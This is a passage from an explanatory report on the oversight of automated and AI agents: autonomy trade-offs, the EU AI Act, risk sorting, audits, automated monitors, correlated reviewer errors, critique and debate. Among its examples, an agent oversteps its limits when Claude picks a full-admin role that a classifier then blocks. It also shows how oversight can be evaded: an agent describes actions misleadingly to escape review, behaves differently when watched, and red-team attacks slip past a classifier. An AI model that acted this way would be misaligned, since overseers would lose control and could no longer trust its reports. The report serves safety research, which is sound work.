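The rover therefore makes many decisions on board. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Their breakdown by mode gives a lower figure, with 75% of the distance driven in the standard obstacle-avoidance mode and 23% in a mode that only follows the path sent from Earth. In the standard mode, the rover avoids hazards its cameras detect and "keep-out zones" that people have marked. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the zones are a form of control that people exercise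 in advance, so they work without a live link.

In June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one Martian day, a record, and chose its own path for 403 of them. It also passed the older rover Curiosity's total distance in a third of the time. Maimone and colleagues attribute this partly to better on-board computing and partly to a mission plan with long drives between scientific sites.

Until recently, Perseverance needed people to work out its exact location. Small errors added up during a drive, and its estimated position could be wrong by up to 35 metres. If the rover seemed too close to dangerous ground, it stopped and sent a panorama to Earth for experts to match with orbital images. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), this could take a day or more. A program on the rover now does it in about two minutes. Engineers first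 tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right location every time. Experts had already worked out those locations, so in this case the engineers had a list of correct answers.

People on Earth are still useful when conditions are unusual. In late 2024, the rover crossed ground so featureless that it often couldn't measure its own movement from camera images, and two drives ended early. The planners judged the ground firm enough to relax the rule for the next drive, requiring a successful measurement only every 20 metres. The rover lost driving time waiting for this decision, but it was safe while it stood still. A driving mistake can be permanent. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

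### Responding to computer attacks

An attack on a computer network can continue while a human decides how to respond. Security companies measure "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, puts the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds.

Human analysts can keep up with average attacks but not the fastest ones. *SherAgent* reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, so an analyst who started immediately could finish before a typical breakout. Analysts often can't start immediately because other alerts are waiting. SANS, a security training organisation, calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each.

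After someone understands the alert, the response takes more time. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), a team with an AI assistant resolved most incidents during the initial assessment, which took 10 to 30 minutes, or during containment, which took 30 to 120 minutes. Some actions, such as restarting a service, still needed human approval. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes software that analyses five minutes of activity in under two minutes, and notes that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time. Some ransomware can finish encrypting files in under five minutes.

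Automatic responses are faster, but they also make mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates responses to 73 attacks over two days. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under another, a language model isolated a machine or user when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged harmless and sent the rest to a person:

| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts when confident |
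|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful isolations a day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

The model was three times as fast but contained only about half as many attacks, partly because it closed some real ones as harmless. Requiring 95% confidence reduced wrongful isolations to 1.3 a day. An owner could let the model isolate machines immediately and have people review the isolations and any alerts it would otherwise close. The simulation didn't test this combination. Isolation would stay fast and is easy to reverse, but people would have to review many more than six alerts a day.

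Approval is also only one source of delay. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, reports that in 2022 a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, which might then install ransomware. By 2025, the median handover took 22 seconds, because the first group often installs the second group's tools in advance. Yet intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. Eliminating a 20-minute approval would save time equal to about 0.1% of that period, so many organisations would gain more from better detection.

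### Knight Capital and the lack of a timely stop

Automated trading shows the opposite danger, that a system can do harm before anyone can stop it. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an obsolete function began sending unintended orders, which led to about four million trades.

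No person could have approved these trades individually, because even at one second each it would have taken 46 days without a break. Knight's staff tried to intervene, but they didn't understand the fault. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have halted trading without any diagnosis. If the loss had grown evenly, it would have reached about $10 million after one minute. Such a limit sometimes halts trading for no good reason. Ten needless halts a year, at $100,000 each, would cost $1 million a year. The limit would still pay for itself if it prevented a $450 million loss more than once in 450 years.

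Knight's software followed rules that people had written, so this kind of failure can happen without a learning system. The server agent's owner could use a similar limit, such as stopping all deletions once the agent has deleted 50 files in a minute. People could then take their time to investigate.

### Reasons to accept the delay

The break-even rule favours approval when a harmful action would cause a large loss, and the case is stronger if the harm is irreversible. The owner's estimate of the chance of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the agent's mistakes are reversible, she can discover this from the first few and add more supervision, but that would be too late if the first mistake published every customer's medical records. It may be reasonable to spend a few dollars per action on delay to avoid that risk, even if her best estimate is that approval costs slightly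 more than the losses it prevents.

Accountability is another reason to have a named person approve an action, because someone then has to answer for it, which may encourage care. But that person may have little power over the system. Htin calls such people "liability sponges". His example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. The driver was supposed to be watching the road, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly. Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently.

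People affected by a decision may also want a human to make it, even if the human is no more accurate. Someone who loses a housing benefit may reasonably expect to explain her circumstances to an official who can change the outcome. This concern is about legitimacy, so making the software more accurate doesn't resolve it. A human doesn't always have to approve the decision in advance, because a right of appeal can provide the same hearing without delaying every case, but an appeal is a poor substitute if the person has lost her home before anyone hears it.

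A reviewer who approves hundreds of cases an hour gives nobody a real hearing. Htin also points out that social workers who use predictive software can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing bias if they follow a biased recommendation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Many AI agents fall outside this category, and an ordinary company's server agent probably would too.

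Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. Much of this is what Manheim and Homewood would call control, although the Act calls it oversight.

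The requirement doesn't apply yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues say a key reason was the delay in technical standards, which should explain how to meet the requirements. They expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026.

Htin's main criticism is that laws like this require a person to be present without ensuring that she can oversee the system. He cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. The pilots were trained, present and fully authorised to take over. But when the system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, they didn't check the engine instruments for several minutes, and they couldn't recover when the autopilot disengaged.

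The criticism is partly unfair because the Act does mention capacity. Article 14 requires that systems can be "effectively overseen", and another article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate or response time, so Article 14 leaves it unclear whether a well-trained reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions would be enough.

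Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to build oversight measures into the system or specify them for deployers, but doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the specified measures. Deployers do have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that people can follow what an AI agent is doing in real time, or that there is always a safe state in which to stop it. For example, stopping the server agent halfway through moving a database could leave part of the data on each machine.

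Manheim and Homewood argue that a company should have to show why its supervision is sufficient, since the mere presence of a human in the loop doesn't establish this. They propose a standard record for each method of supervision. For the server agent's permanent deletions, it might read:

- Method: an engineer approves each deletion.
- Timing and type: before the action, as human control.
- Risk: the loss of data that someone needs.
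- Human involvement: two reviewers a day, spending 90 seconds on each of 400 deletions.
- Conditions: the reviewer can see what each file contains and who uses it, and no deletion is urgent.
- Ways it can fail: fatigue, a long queue, or a misleading description from the agent.
- Review: monthly tests with planted deletions, measuring the catch rate, false alarms and response times.

A regulator can check a record like this, and it also shows when an arrangement has stopped working. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. This may depend on a passenger noticing that the car has stopped. If the company starts using the same car for deliveries with nobody inside, the company needs another way to detect the problem.

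## Using samples and automated reviewers where people cannot check everything

Two reviewers can approve the server agent's 400 daily deletions, but nobody looks at its other 19,600 actions. The owner can require human approval only for the most serious actions, check a random sample of the others, or have another program review everything.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Human approval is most needed for actions that could do serious harm and can't be undone. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) divide the uses of AI agents into four tiers on this basis. The critical tier covers irreversible harm, for instance in healthcare. The lower tiers cover significant but recoverable harm (deploying code), limited consequences (scheduling) and work that someone can easily verify. The researchers based the tiers on their own judgement and haven't tested whether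 using them reduces harm.

One tier for a whole system is too coarse for the server agent, whose work ranges from trivial to disastrous. Anthropic grades harm action by action, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a database in live use scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The server agent's owner could sort its actions in a similar way:

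| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Moving a temporary file to the holding area | The agent acts, and people audit a sample |
| Restarting a server that customers are using | An automated reviewer decides first |
| Deleting data permanently | A person approves |
| Deleting a customer's only copy | A guard always blocks it |

If 40 of the 400 daily deletions are permanent, approving those 40 takes one person an hour a day. Anthropic has moved most of its subscribers to automated approval but still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

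Sorting fails if the agent's description of an action decides its class. Suppose the agent mistakes a folder of invoices for temporary files and describes deleting it as "clearing temporary files". That description puts the deletion in the class that needs no human approval, so the mistake that makes it harmful also keeps reviewers from seeing it. If two of the agent's 20 daily harmful actions escaped review this way, even perfect reviewers would stop only 90% of the harmful actions, short of the 99% the owner needs.

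A command's name can also be misleading. By June 2026, about 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. A Python program could add two numbers or erase a database, and the same kind of command runs both. Anthropic's auto mode ignores such rules.

A safer method is to have a program outside the agent work out what the action would do. Before a deletion, it could check whether another copy exists and whether anything is using the file. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, because a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code to a public one. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier compared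 the role's permissions with the request and blocked the action.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's programming agent Codex that works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. Review depends on where an action takes effect, so Codex can't avoid it by describing the action differently. Actions that stay inside the sandbox don't trigger review, so the owner must keep anything valuable out of it.

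### Auditing a random sample

For actions that nobody approves beforehand, the owner can have people judge a random sample afterwards. At 90 seconds each, 300 actions take 7.5 hours, slightly more than one reviewer's productive day. If a share $p$ of all actions is harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^{300}$:

| True rate of harmful actions | Chance of at least one in the sample |
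|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |

These figures are correct only if the auditors recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only 60%, the last figure falls from 95% to 84%.

Finding one harmful action in a day's sample doesn't show that version 1 has become worse, because this happens on about a quarter of ordinary days. The owner could instead investigate when a day's sample contains two or more. At version 1's usual rate of harmful actions, this rule would cause a needless investigation about once every 27 days. If the rate rose tenfold, the rule would have an 80% chance of triggering an investigation on the first day.

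Reviewing the sample catches few harmful actions, and only after they have happened. The sample covers 1.5% of the agent's actions, so on an average day it contains 0.3 of the 20 harmful ones. It is also too small to confirm the owner's claim quickly. At 300 actions a day, judging the 300,000 harmless actions that the zero-failure rule requires would take 1,000 days.

The owner can find more harmful actions in the same hours by sampling risky actions more heavily. If deletions cause all the harm, 5% of them are harmful, so a random sample of 60 deletions has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. Judging those 60 takes an hour and a half. She should spend some of the remaining time on other actions. A program outside the agent should also choose the sample after the actions have run, so that the agent can't behave differently when someone will check.

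### Automated reviewers of live actions

An automated reviewer judges every action, either before it runs or soon afterwards. Like the graders that developers use in testing, it is usually a language model, but its verdict can block an action. It also doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

People still take part in these arrangements. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

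An automated reviewer that checks records afterwards can reduce a huge volume to a few that people read. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal programming agents in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, raised a moderate alert and went to human reviewers. Many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. People could keep up with that number, but it doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

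OpenAI also has a model review every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to these reviews are positive. The reactions suggest that the model's comments are useful, but they don't show how many bugs it misses. Trębacz also warns that developers may come to rely on the reviewer too much, in which case they could catch fewer errors than they would without it.

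### Where the checking of checkers can end

An automated reviewer is a learning system, so a validator needs evidence that it works. If that evidence comes from another model, that model needs validating too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial in which a language model wrote reviews of papers for the AI conference AAAI. The organisers drew 100 of these reviews at random and used a commercial detection service to look for invented citations. The service could also make mistakes. Even if a perfect service found no invented citations in the 100 reviews, that would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

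The chain of models checking models can end at evidence that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. One source is planted errors, since whoever planted them knows the right verdict. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes this for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Each training task comes with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, and the developers test that program on outcomes they already know to be right or wrong. For a task that ends with a list of approved items, they might give the program a list with one item missing. If the program accepts the list, they revise the program.

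The developers of a reviewer shouldn't see all the planted errors, because they could tune it to those examples. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with simulated attacks and shared the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a set it had kept back. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard to detect, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary work.

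Proofs can also end the regress. A verified guard works no matter how badly the automated reviewer performs, but only against harms that someone can define precisely.

For everything else, the validator can look at what happened, such as whether a service went down. According to ZenML, developers inside OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments, which suggests that many of the comments were useful. When the server agent's owner traces an outage to the action that caused it, she can also check what the reviewer had decided about it. This evidence comes late, and a quiet data leak may never produce any.

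### Reviewers that miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. The share of harmful actions that get past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. The server agent takes 20 harmful actions a day, so an average of 0.2 a day get through, which is the rate the owner tolerates. If the second reviewer instead misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get through, or one a day.

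Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands shows how little a second reviewer can add. The classifier alone stopped 937, and adding a human tester would have stopped only six more. This is partly because the testers caught few commands overall, but they also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, stopping 5.2% of those compared with 14.6% of the ones it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses. Perhaps the commands that the classifier misjudged as harmless also looked harmless to people.

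Language models share mistakes with each other too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This is a concern for OpenAI's code review because, according to Trębacz, the same Codex model writes and reviews the code.

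Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel of different models is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that reduced the server agent's related actions to fewer independent tests also works for votes:

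$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above the equivalent of 2.6 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

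Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But a test in which models chose the better of two replies also gave about two effective votes. Weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

A validator should therefore look for reviewers that use different evidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, a model of the same size from a different developer was as good at detecting errors as a much stronger model. On trivia questions the stronger model did better, presumably because it could answer more of them correctly.

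A program that follows formal rules differs even more from a language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that calls in a logic checker whenever five models split three to two. One more vote could change the result in those cases, but the checker can't help when all five models make the same mistake. For the server agent, a program that tests whether a service still responds would be a better second reviewer than another model reading the same log.

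### Splitting a task into parts

In the cases so far, the reviewer could recognise a harmful action if she looked carefully. Some work is too difficult for her to judge even with care, such as a long program or a scientific argument outside her field. Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean methods meant to let people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

One method is to divide the work into parts that a person can check. To decide whether the server agent may delete a large archive, a reviewer might check separately whether a second copy exists, whether it is complete, and whether any contract requires the company to keep the original. A person or an automated system then combines the answers.

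Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this in a study with over 420 participants. The language model GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. Parts on which its confidence was below 80% went to people, and the model assembled the final answer. The researchers used 191 questions on which the model had been least confident overall. Accuracy changed very differently from one kind of question to another:

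| Questions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Long reading passages (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Facts found by searching (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three collections) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | −41.7 |

The individual figures are rough because only about 15 of the 191 questions came from GPQA. The gain on reading passages is also weak evidence about human judgement, since only 0.5% of those parts went to people. Most of that gain probably came from the model's own work on smaller questions.

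The failure on deception is more informative. Some questions were about whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. When the conversation was about gardening, the model divided the task into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the suspicious behaviour. The model's confidence also predicted whether its answers to these questions were right no better than chance, so it was useless for deciding what to send to people. As with sorting actions by risk, the method depended on the judgement of the system people were supposed to be checking.

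Some parts of a divided task may also remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts can disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate the whole conclusion. Dividing the task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the original task.

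### Critiques written by a model

A reviewer may recognise a flaw once someone points to it, even if she would never have found it herself. A developer can therefore have one model produce an answer and another criticise it before the reviewer decides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy said whether it agreed and why. They then exchanged arguments, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also examined how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict:

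| Proposer and critic / judge | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not clearly different from zero) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not clearly different from zero) | 67% → 53% |

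The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to separate these two causes or to rule out other differences between the models as explanations. The size of the gain also depends on the instructions. With simpler ones, the third pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

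Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as with the full exchange of arguments in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single independent critique may be enough. However, the judges were all models, and a tired person might accept a criticism without checking it, as the weaker judges did.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a study, involving 45 expert scientists, of human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature's journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best-rated human review 48.2%. But the model's individual criticisms were less often correct, and reviews by different models overlapped much more than those by different people. Asking three models for critiques may therefore uncover fewer separate flaws than asking three people.

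Critiques may also change what people look for. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that human reviewers used to draw less than 10% of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. After the release of newer models, whose critiques concentrate on the appendix, the share rose to 27.6%. The most likely explanation is that reviewers use these models to find weaknesses. If so, a person who starts from a critique may spend less time on the paper's central idea.

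### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. If a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, the judge may be able to follow the argument even when she can't solve the problem herself.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI debate helps people correct their judgments, using 507 participants across several experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy was 51.3% before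 and 48.8% after.

The improvement is real but modest, since guessing between two answers gives 50%. Among a larger group of people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An owner could accept the confident verdicts and send the others for further review. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

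Model judges gave mixed results. When no judge was instructed to begin with a false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other tests, the researchers gave some of the judges that instruction. Increasing a panel from three models to seven didn't clearly improve its accuracy. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but did not help panels of seven copies of the same model. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave in about twice as often when they were right as when they were wrong, whereas in the mixed panels they gave in more often when they were wrong.

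Model judges did better in other experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and models judged debates about disputed claims, with the models imitating people of particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. The models were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. Elasky and colleagues' judges also improved with a critic in three pairings. Their critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas Carro and colleagues always assigned one debater the false side. A validator who wants to use debate should therefore test whether it improves her own judges' performance on problems with known answers.

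### Checking single steps

A reviewer can also check each step of the work instead of the final result, as mathematicians do with a proof. This can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. If the server agent misreads which disk is full, correcting that step prevents the wrong deletions that would follow.

Checking every step leads to more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, she has about a 39% chance of objecting at least once in an incident with 50 correct steps. She may then become more lenient, which makes real errors easier to miss.

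Current models can be poor at judging whether they have completed a step. *RoboARCade* (2026) tested four recent models, some with two kinds of visual input, as they controlled a robot. It counted the times a model ended a task as complete or moved from one part of the task to another. Across six set-ups, these decisions were right between 27.7% and 64.0% of the time. Even in the set-up with the best results for ending a task, a third of the tasks the model marked as complete were unfinished. The models checked their own work from images, so a mistake in interpreting the images while acting could also affect the check. A sensor that measures whether an object has reached its place would provide separate evidence.

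Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking steps can also miss a small error that changes the answer when the process as a whole looks sensible. A step check can't find a missing step either. If the server agent deletes a file without looking for a backup, every step before the deletion may be correct, and a reviewer will notice the problem only if they know a backup was necessary.
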